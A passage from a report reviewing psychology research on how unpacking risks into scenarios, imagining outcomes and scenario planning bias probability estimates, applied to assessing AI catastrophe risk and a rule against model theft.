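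Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total probability than they had first given the whole, but only 11 raised their estimate for the whole afterwards. Experience did not prevent this, since eight of the 16 most experienced planners raised their estimate, compared with three of the other 16. With so few people, this difference could be chance.

### Why longer lists add up to more

People may overestimate unlikely events even when they have forgotten nothing. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases and counting how many turn out a certain way. A simple proportion would be too extreme. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it should not conclude that she will always hit it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people allow for this by adding a small number, β, to the count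 on each side. If someone imagines N cases and the event happens in k of them, her estimate is:

(k + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With β equal to 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds instead of 100%. This adjustment usually makes single estimates more accurate, but it pulls them all towards 50%. Small probabilities therefore come out too high, and the excess accumulates when people add them up.

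If an event has a true probability of 50% and a person imagines eight cases, her estimate will average 50%. If she splits the event into five parts with a true probability of 10% each, she will imagine each part happening in an average of 0.8 of the eight cases. Her estimate for each part will then average (0.8 + 1) ÷ 10, or 18%, and the five estimates will add up to 90% on average. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which develops the same model further, shows that in general each additional part adds β ÷ (N + 2β) to the total, which is ten percentage points in this example.

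The model also explains why the Toronto students' two answers added up to about 100%. With only two possibilities, the pull towards 50% raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. The model fits the 164% from Tel Aviv less well. To produce that total with β equal to 1, the physicians would have to have imagined only about one case each, so something else probably contributed too.

Taken literally, the model implies that this person would give 10% even to an impossible pathway, so twenty impossible pathways would add up to 200%. A risk analyst accustomed to small numbers wouldn't do that, but if she rates each of twenty remote pathways just half a percentage point too high, her total will be ten points too high.

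New evidence can also raise the sum of the judged probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that certain university students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The participants judged the probability of each major from one course that the student had taken. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less on average. The totals were higher when the course suited all four majors, as statistics does, than when it suited none of them, as French literature does. A course that fits every major equally well gives no reason to raise all four probabilities, because each student has exactly one of the four majors.

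Evidence for every pathway to a catastrophe can be a good reason to raise the total probability, since the alternative is that no catastrophe happens. The experiment suggests that people may raise it too far, because they count each new fact in favour of every pathway when they judge the pathways one by one.

When an analyst divides a pathway into successive steps, the probabilities are multiplied instead of added. People tend to overrate such chains when they judge them whole. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* found that 78.1% of physicians gave a two-step sequence a higher probability than one of its steps, although a sequence cannot be more likely than any of its steps. Multiplying removes that contradiction but compounds any errors in the steps. If the person who imagines eight cases judges three steps with true probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50%, she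 will on average put them at 26%, 42% and 50%, and get about 5.5% for the pathway instead of 4%. With five steps that are each 95% likely, she will put each at 86% and get 47% instead of 77%. Splitting a pathway into steps can therefore make it look too likely when the steps are improbable, or too unlikely when they are nearly certain.

### Partition dependence

The number of categories affects judgments even when the probabilities have to add up to 100%, an effect called partition dependence. A researcher can ask for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, or for the chance that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the first wording pulled people's estimates towards one half and the second towards one seventh.

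In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied how the problem affects professional risk analysis. They argued that people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

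This effect does not require forgetting, so it could add to the errors that people made with the car fault trees. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. The students who saw the shorter tree would then tend to give each remaining branch more, even if they remembered all the missing causes.

The same pull makes it hard to set the size of the residual category. If an analyst lists four pathways and adds "all other causes", she has five entries, so the equal share is 20%. If she lists nine pathways, it is 10%. Some of that drop is justified if the added pathways were previously part of the residual category. But the equal share also falls to 10% if she only splits her original four pathways into nine, which takes nothing out of the residual category.

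The choice of categories also affects the estimated benefit of a measure. In the worked example of the security rule, the efficacies on the four pathways were 80%, 50%, 10% and 0%, and the relative risk reduction was 49%. If the analyst gave the four pathways equal probabilities, the reduction would be 35%. If she split theft by criminals into three kinds, each with an efficacy of 80%, and gave all six entries equal probabilities, it would be 50%. Partition dependence would pull her estimate towards 35% with the four-entry list and towards 50% with the six-entry list, although the rule and the dangers are the same.

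The effect persists when money is at stake. *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price can be read as a probability. One took place in a laboratory, and the other used bets on basketball and World Cup football over several weeks. In both, a set of outcomes tended to have a higher total price when the market divided it into more contracts. Prices from horse racing and from markets in economic statistics fitted the same pattern. Other explanations could account for some of the four results, but the researchers found none that explained all four.

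### When a longer description lowers the estimate

Unpacking an event into scenarios does not always raise its judged probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions have the same correct answer because each covers every type of pet.

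Estimates for the general descriptions averaged 56.2%. Adding a fitting example, like tarantulas, barely changed the average (57.3%), but adding a poor example, like horses, lowered it to 44.6%. Psychologists call it superadditivity when people give the parts or the list a lower estimate than the general description.

The poor example lowered the students' estimates only when it was part of the question, not when it was merely on their minds. Another group memorised a list of words that included "horses" before answering the general question, and averaged 55.0%. People seem to think of a category through its most typical members, and a named example may replace those members instead of adding to them.

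Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, confirmed that naming typical examples made no difference to the estimate and naming atypical ones lowered it. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Typical examples tend not to change the estimate because people would have thought of them anyway. Atypical examples lower it when they seem less likely than the examples they replace, and raise it when they seem more likely.

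Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) reported superadditivity with just two complementary possibilities: when people saw little support for either, their probability judgments added up to less than 100%. This directly challenges support theory, which predicts that the two judgments will add up to 100%.

Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011) often found this effect in the six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, especially when people could already bring the details to mind. They argue that a complicated description takes more effort to understand, and that people treat this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

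The variety of the examples also affects the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked people how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher estimates than similar ones. In the largest experiment, the averages were equivalent to about 66% for varied examples and 60% for similar ones. The researchers tested whether varied examples raised estimates by bringing more of the category to mind, but found no evidence that they did.

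If the effect carries over to risk lists, an analyst who names three kinds of cyberattack before "any other cause" may get a lower overall estimate from her experts than one who names a cyberattack, an accident and a war. People who write their own lists tend to list similar ideas in clusters, so their estimates may also be lower.

Nearly all of these exceptions come from experiments in which people gave one number for a whole list. They are a good reason to doubt that reading a list of scenarios always raises someone's overall estimate, but they are much weaker evidence about scenario enumeration, where the analyst judges each pathway separately and adds up the results. In experiments that used that procedure, the total was usually higher than the probability judged for the event as a whole.

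### Which figure is closer to the truth?

If people give two different probabilities for the same event, at least one is wrong, but you can't tell which from the difference alone. In the experiment on causes of death, unpacking natural causes gave a more accurate estimate, 73% rather than 58%, since natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States. But the students also gave a higher total when the researchers divided unnatural deaths into accidents, homicides and other causes. Their estimate for unnatural deaths was already far too high, so unpacking made it less accurate.

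Splitting an event therefore makes estimates more accurate when people have underestimated it, for example because they forgot some of the ways it could happen, and less accurate when their estimate was already too high. The physicians in Tel Aviv are an example of the second case, since all four of their averages were above the frequencies in the medical literature. Hill says that long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person left the search area and the planners were too slow to look outside it. This suggests that planners often start with too low a figure for the "rest of the world", though it does not show that 72% would be better than 19%.

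A longer list of scenarios may correct experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe if they have overlooked important pathways, but it will probably increase the error if they already overestimate rare events. An analyst relying on their estimate does not know which of these is true.

Some recent experiments do have a correct answer, because the researchers told people the probabilities. In 2023 Karmarkar and Kupor reported that people who saw a risk broken down into its causes, with a small probability for each, rated the total risk lower than people who saw only the total. They called this the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and ran six more. In one scenario, participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also saw the 58% divided among seven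 kinds of flea, with about 8% for each. Participants then rated the total risk on a slider.

Breaking down the risk lowered the average rating by 0.70 standard deviations in an experiment with about 400 people. Most people still answered close to 58%, but a minority gave very low answers, and some explained that they had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. A pie chart reduced the difference to 0.23 standard deviations. The difference disappeared in another experiment, in which participants first solved a similar addition problem about car ownership.

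The pie chart closed less of the gap in other scenarios. In one, people read 21 ways a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system, but the text did not state that these totaled 96%. The gap was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one.

These people did not have to estimate anything, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well an analyst judges her pathways. They are more relevant to people who read her results. An official who sees a table of ten pathways at 1% each may think the total risk is about 1%, even if the analyst correctly puts it at 10%.

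To find out which procedure gives analysts better estimates, a researcher would need people to estimate the probability of real events whose outcomes later become known. She could randomly assign each person to judge the whole event, judge it after reading a list of its causes, or judge each cause and add up the answers, and then compare the groups' Brier scores. The events would have to include rare ones, because a method that corrects underestimates for common events could still produce overestimates for rare ones.

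Search and rescue would be a good place to start testing whether listing scenarios improves probability estimates. Planners already write down the probability that the missing person is in each segment of the search area, or outside it in the "rest of the world", and a search usually ends with someone learning where the person was. Hill calls for research on how well calibrated these estimates are. If some teams listed the ways the person could have left the search area before estimating and others did not, a few hundred completed searches could show whether listing improved the estimates.

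## Does imagining a scenario make it seem more likely?

An analyst estimating how likely criminals are to steal an AI model and attack with it has to picture who the thieves are, how they get in and what they do next. Psychologists call this mental simulation. Since the 1970s they have run experiments in which everyone judges the probability of the same event, but only some people picture it first. Those who do usually give a higher probability.

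### Judging an event by how easily it can be imagined

Before he worked on support theory, Tversky studied this question with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) distinguishes between recalling examples of an event and constructing one. People can judge how often flights are late by recalling examples. But to judge whether the United States will send troops to secure Saudi oilfields in the next ten years, one of the paper's examples, they have to construct a course of events that ends that way. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people then use a rule of thumb called the simulation heuristic, judging how probable an outcome is by how easily they can imagine getting to it from the present situation.

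They compared it to running a computer model many times and counting the outcomes. That works well for estimating a probability if the model is good and there are many runs. A person imagining scenarios may manage only a few, and how easily she imagines each one depends on her knowledge and habits as well as on the world.

Ease of imagining can matter even when it carries no information. Kahneman and Tversky told students about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a ride to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty, and 96% of the students said Mr Tees would be more upset.

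Kahneman and Tversky also described a convincing scenario as one in which each step seems normal given the one before and nothing surprising has to happen. From informal observation, they thought that how plausible a story seems depends much more on its weakest step than on its number of steps. Judging stories this way would lead to large errors. For example, someone who looks for the weakest step would prefer a story with six steps that are each 80% likely to a story with two steps at 60% and 90%, even though the first has a probability of 26% and the second 54%.

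Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized two further biases, though they said that research was lacking. The first is that people overrate outcomes caused by dramatic events and underrate those caused by slow change. The second is that people overrate an outcome that has one plausible route and underrate one that can happen in many unlikely ways. If they were right, a list of AI catastrophes would give too much weight to sudden attacks and too little to a gradual loss of control.

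### What happens when people imagine an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, even though the two predictions should rise together.

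Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and found that they then thought the event they had imagined was more likely to happen to them. The same researchers also tested homeowners who would soon be able to buy cable television. Some heard a description of its benefits, while others were asked to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest. This result is weaker evidence than the other experiments that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because imagining the service may simply have made people want it.

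Trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

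This result matters for scenario enumeration because some pathways on a list are easier to picture than others. Most people have seen a film about a theft, but few can picture in detail how a model would escape its developer's control. In the worked example of the security rule, theft by criminals had a probability of 4% and escape had a probability of 2%. If an analyst doubles the first because it is vivid and halves the second because it is hard to picture, her total rises from 10% to 13%. The estimated relative risk reduction rises from 49% to about 62%, even though she has not changed her estimate of how well the rule works on any pathway.

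The wording of a probability can change how easily people imagine examples. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments with mock jurors in a murder case, in which the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

### Why imagining has this effect

The simplest explanation is availability, since an event that someone has just pictured comes to mind easily. Derek Koehler, the other author of support theory, proposed a more specific explanation in a review of these experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In his account, to imagine an outcome, a person has to assume temporarily that it is true and then judge how well it fits what she knows. That assumption leads her to look for facts that fit the outcome and affects how she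 interprets them, so she gives other outcomes too little attention.

According to this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. Carroll's experiments support this, since students who also explained the imagined result gave about the same estimates as students who only imagined it.

Explaining an imagined outcome can affect which facts people remember, which is part of how the outcome comes to seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave students a page of facts about two invented high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Some students then explained why one team had won, though they knew the game had not taken place. Among students who had explained a big Medway win, 71% of the facts they later remembered that favoured one team or the other favoured Medway. The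 figure was 53% among those who had explained a big Norwood win and 62% among those who had explained nothing.

People may not notice that their opinion has moved. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, asked students how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in a week. Over the next few weeks, 27 of them twice imagined replacing those drinks with something else. Their reported average fell from 9.0 to 4.9 drinks, and when asked to recall their first answers, they gave an average of 6.2. The 21 students in the comparison group, who imagined giving up cigarettes, hardly changed their reports and remembered their first answers fairly well. The experiment was small and concerned habits rather than probabilities, but it is a reason for an analyst to write down her first estimate before she pictures the pathway.

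It is well established that imagining or explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman list experiments by several research groups on elections, sport, psychiatric patients and people's own success at solving anagrams. In one series, the increased confidence lasted a week. But most of the participants were students, and knowledge of the subject gives some protection. In two of Hirt and Markman's experiments, the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the sport, though no one has comparable knowledge of AI catastrophes.

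Imagination does not always mislead people. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 experiment in which people judged the risk from the coronavirus more accurately when they imagined the consequences of an infection and received the facts. In that case there was a known risk to compare their estimates with.

### Detail makes a story convincing

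The physicians' error, rating a two-step medical sequence as more likely than one of its steps, is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that professional forecasters made the same error.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The typical estimates were about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so the more specific scenario received an estimate more than three times as high.

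*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, rejects the objection that the first group took "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. It argues that this was impossible, because each group saw only one of the statements. A better objection is that no single forecaster contradicted himself. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland were given a reason for a suspension that the others had to think of themselves and may have overlooked, so the 0.14% could have been too low rather than the 0.47% too high.

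Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of such causal links. They told 115 students that a survey had picked Mr F. at random from the adult men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. In another version, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. This removed the connection between age and the heart attack, and only 29% of 90 students made the error.

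Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, as adding a cause does. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked several conclusions the police might reach by how likely they were. For half of the students, one conclusion was "he killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked it above drug addiction. For the other half, it was "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it above drug addiction, although this version excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other motive. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive raises an event's judged probability when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing that would come to mind.

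Later experimenters have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, and researchers mostly disagree about how people understand the question. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the error. Tversky and Kahneman let 125 students bet real money on sequences of dice rolls without using the word "probability", and 65% chose a sequence even though they could have bet on a shorter one contained within it, which was therefore more likely to appear. People make the error much less often when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

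In a list of AI risks, entries that read like stories can mislead an analyst. "Criminals bribe a technician at a data centre, copy a model and use it to shut down a power grid" is just one way criminals could steal a model and attack with it. She may still find it at least as believable as the general description and give it the whole 4%. She has then overrated that story and left out thefts that don't involve a technician or a power grid. If the rule under study would stop bribery but not hacking, her estimate of how well the rule prevents theft as a whole will be wrong.

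### Does imagining an alternative correct the error?

If people overrate an outcome because they have briefly assumed it to be true, making them imagine a different outcome should reduce the error. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments. In the first, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and judged whether a taste for risk goes with success at the job. The information was balanced to support no conclusion. Students who had explained why risk-takers do better averaged 10.1 on a 13-point scale, where high numbers mean that risk-taking goes with success. Those who had explained why risk-takers do worse averaged 5.9, and those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. Groups that had explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they had explained.

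Explaining an alternative helped even when it favoured the same side. In the football experiment, with 548 participants, students who explained both a narrow and a big win for the same team made predictions close to those of students who had explained nothing. The facts they remembered still favoured the team they had written about. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second outcome reminds people that the result is uncertain, and that they then consider further possibilities without being told to.

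The second explanation has to be believable, as the third experiment showed. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball followers estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division.

| What they had explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| A win by the Expos | 68.6% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
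| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45.1% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining how they might win did almost nothing to correct the estimate for the Expos. Each row represents only about 19 people, so the figures are rough, but the gap between the Marlins and the believable teams is too large to be due to chance alone.

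Considering an alternative brought people back to the estimate they would have made without imagining anything, but that estimate may have been poor. People who had explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher and four other teams not far behind. If the Phillies had about the same chance as the Expos, only 8% was left for the other five teams.

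*The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood* (Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas, 1997) examines different causes of one outcome rather than different outcomes, which is closer to what a risk analyst does when she lists pathways. According to *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999), participants read short stories, such as one about a firefighter who died on duty, judged the probability of a given cause, such as smoke inhalation, and wrote down what they had thought of. Those who had considered several causes gave the stated one a lower probability. People who already doubted the stated cause may simply have looked for others, but the second experiment varied how likely the alternatives were, and this also changed the judgment. Dougherty and colleagues think people quickly discard scenarios that don't fit the facts and look for a leading candidate,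 so a long list of alternatives may shrink to one or two before anyone estimates a probability.

Niedermeier cites two other sets of studies, in which people read murder mysteries and new suspects did not reliably lower their belief in the first suspect's guilt. He suggests that the first suspect had become the default explanation, which people keep unless something can replace it. In his own four experiments, mock jurors considered a lawsuit against a bus company for running over a dog. They ruled against the company less often when they could easily imagine another explanation.

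Even a successful correction may depend little on the evidence. In an experiment by McDonald that Niedermeier describes, people who read three equally good explanations of a strange event gave a particular one a probability of about 33%, and people who read five gave it about 20%. Those answers are reasonable if the explanations really are equally good. An analyst's pathways are seldom equally plausible, but partition dependence would still pull her estimates towards equal probabilities.

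### When ten alternatives are worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that trying to think of many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. The students then listed either two or ten ways the war could have gone differently.

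In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who did not know the outcome gave either side a 55% chance of winning on average. Students who listed two ways for the loser to win gave the loser a 45% chance, and those who had to list ten gave it 24%. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the actual winner's victory would have seemed beforehand.

| Second experiment | Chance given to the winner |
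|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew, and listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to find ten alternatives thought of about nine and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that there were few ways for the war to end differently. This is the simulation heuristic again, and it would also explain why thinking about the Marlins didn't help the baseball followers. In both cases people struggled to imagine an alternative, and became surer of the original outcome or stayed as sure as before.

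The effect of this difficulty depends on how people explain it. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), students listed four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 presidential election could have gone differently. Listing twelve again increased hindsight bias, except when students attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same increase when people just tensed their brows, as if concentrating hard, while thinking of alternatives. The brow result is less trustworthy because attempts to replicate effects of facial muscles on judgment have had mixed results.

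These experiments had only about 20 people in each group, and largely the same researchers repeated them. They also concern the past. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, found that the more often people imagined past events that never happened, the less plausible those events seemed, while repeatedly imagining a future event has the opposite effect. They suggest that people who repeatedly imagine a different past are reminded each time of what really happened. A risk analyst doesn't know the outcome, so the backfiring may be weaker or absent for her. In the Oklahoma experiments on students' majors, naming further candidates reduced overconfidence, which suggests that considering alternatives can help people who don't know the answer.

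If the backfiring carries over, it would affect reviews of safety measures. A reviewer who must find ten ways round a security rule and runs out after six may conclude that the rule is sound, even though six ways round it ought to worry her.

### Plans, and picturing a measure at work

Kahneman and Tversky thought the simulation heuristic would do most harm in planning. Each step of a plan is likely to work, so it is easy to imagine the whole plan succeeding. When a plan fails, the cause is usually a surprise, and there are many possible surprises, each too unlikely to seem worth imagining. Suppose a rule against model theft fails if any one of 20 things goes wrong, and each has an independent 3% chance of going wrong. The rule then has only a 54% chance of working, even though someone checking the 20 things one by one would find that each will probably be fine.

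People's predictions about their own work show this optimism, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They actually took just over 55 days on average, longer than their worst-case prediction.

Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) tried to correct this by having people describe a pessimistic scenario for a task, alone or with an optimistic one, before predicting when they would finish. The pessimistic scenarios had little or no influence on the predictions. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, by contrast, imagining one believable alternative was enough to change people's predictions. The results may differ because people want and intend to finish their own work on time, while few of the students cared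 whether Norwood beat Medway. If so, the people who designed a safety measure will probably gain less from imagining its failure than outsiders would.

Estimating a safety measure's efficacy is close to planning, because the analyst pictures the measure interrupting a pathway to catastrophe. This requires her to assume temporarily that the measure works, which is the step Koehler blames for overconfidence. The experiments on imagined outcomes did not cover safety measures, so the size of the error in efficacy estimates is unknown, but there is no obvious reason these estimates would be exempt.

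Where she interrupts the pathway may also depend on how she tells the story. Kahneman and Tversky had students read about Mr Jones, who died when a truck driven by a drugged teenager hit his car at a crossing. The students then completed the sentence "If only…" as his family might, and they mostly undid the accident by putting something unusual back to normal. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and 33 students changed the route while 2 changed the time he left work. In the other version he had left unusually early, and 16 changed the time while 8 changed the route. Nobody suggested that he could have reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, which would also have saved him.

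They also changed whatever they were paying attention to. When students spoke for Mr Jones's family, 28% mentioned the teenager. When they spoke for the teenager's family, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the car keys from him. Kahneman and Tversky called the study preliminary, and it was about grief after an accident, not the design of safeguards. But an analyst who imagines a model's theft from the company's side will easily see how better locks would have prevented it, and so may rate them highly. If she imagined it from the thieves' side, she might notice that they had other ways in.

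## Does scenario planning improve forecasts?

In scenario planning, a group imagines several contrasting futures and tests its plans against each one. Government agencies in the United States and France started using it in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it in the late 1960s. Shell's successful response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 drew other companies to the method. By 1981, 38% of America's thousand largest companies reported using it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

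Planners generally don't present scenario planning as a way to forecast. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe it as a help with strategy and learning "without trying to predict the future". But spending a day imagining four futures may still change people's expectations. Researchers can check whether the new expectations are more accurate, whether people hold them more confidently, and whether people change their plans because of them.

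### Four futures from two uncertainties

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard version of scenario planning, called "Intuitive Logics", into eight stages. The group chooses an issue and lists the forces that could affect it. It draws diagrams of how those forces influence one another, grouping them into clusters that each lead to one outcome, such as the number of deaths from a virus. For each cluster, it describes the two most extreme outcomes that still seem plausible. It then picks the two clusters that are most uncertain and matter most, and combines their extreme outcomes to get a grid of four futures. In the last two stages, it notes the main features of each future and writes a story of how it comes about. The group can then test any plan against all four.

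The rule in the worked example requires AI companies to guard their models against theft and screen their customers. A planning group assessing this rule might decide that the two biggest uncertainties are who holds the most capable models and how hard AI systems are to control. The table gives invented figures for the share of the risk that the rule would remove in each future.

| | Systems are easy to control | Systems are hard to control |
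|---|---|---|
| A few companies hold the best models | 70% | 40% |
| Anyone can download the best models | 10% | 0% |

Unlike the earlier list of four pathways, the grid shows that the rule depends on a few companies holding the models. A government might respond by adding a rule about which models companies may release.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that recommends scenario planning for AI risk, also shows why planners use so few uncertainties. One study it reviews listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values between them, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. Using only two uncertainties keeps the number of scenarios to a manageable four, but all four will omit any danger that depends on a third uncertainty.

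### Why many planners refuse to give probabilities

When told that their scenarios are uncalibrated, planners often reply that the scenarios were never forecasts. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, explain that a detailed story has an "infinitesimal" chance of coming true exactly as written, so planners see little point in estimating it. Planners intend the whole set of scenarios to mark the bounds of what could happen. They also doubt that people can make valid probability estimates for one-off events, and they object to averaging experts' conflicting probabilities instead of asking why the experts disagree. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, say planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything but plausibility.

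The reply works for a group that only wants to find the weak points in a plan. A group that gives no probabilities can't give miscalibrated ones, but it also can't say how much risk a measure removes. Suppose the top row of the grid accounts for 80% of the total risk and the bottom row for 20%, with each row's share divided equally between its two futures. The rule then removes 45% of the risk. If the rows' shares are swapped, it removes 15%. Partition dependence suggests that many readers who see four boxes without weights will weight them equally, which gives 30%.

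A plan that does tolerably well in every future usually costs more than one made for the most likely future, and whether the extra protection is worth the money depends on how likely the bad futures are. Planners therefore still need probabilities for their scenarios, though they sometimes argue that such a plan makes them unnecessary.

Asking people what is "plausible" also probably doesn't free them from thinking about probability. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 university graduates recruited online. Each person studied diagrams of the forces behind coronavirus deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, then gave a high and a low value for each at a future date. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. The average gap between the high and low house price was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and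 £193,000 for "surprising". For coronavirus deaths, the difference between "probable" and "plausible" could easily have been due to chance.

The participants worked individually on one stage of the exercise, without the experts and discussion of a real workshop. But planners rely on the word "plausible" to broaden people's thinking at that stage, and it did so very little. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest asking for surprising outcomes, which widens the range but does not show whether the wider range is the right size.

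### Accuracy

Most experiments that score forecasts against a correct answer concern sales. Schnaars and Topol (1987) asked people to forecast sales from past figures, and also gave some of them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), who later ran a similar experiment, report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

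Sixty-eight business students in Turkey received 20 weeks of artificial demand figures for each of six phones and tablets. Each figure was 125 units plus or minus random noise, so the best forecast for the following week was always 125. One group saw only the figures. Two other groups also read a good and a bad scenario for each product, such as favourable reviews and a dispute with a supplier, in mild or strong language.

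| What the students received | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Figures only | 16.9 units |
| Figures and mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Figures and strong scenarios | 23.4 units |

Standard forecasting software missed by 10.7 units using the same figures. The students with scenarios also made worse decisions about how many of each product to manufacture, apparently because their forecasts were worse.

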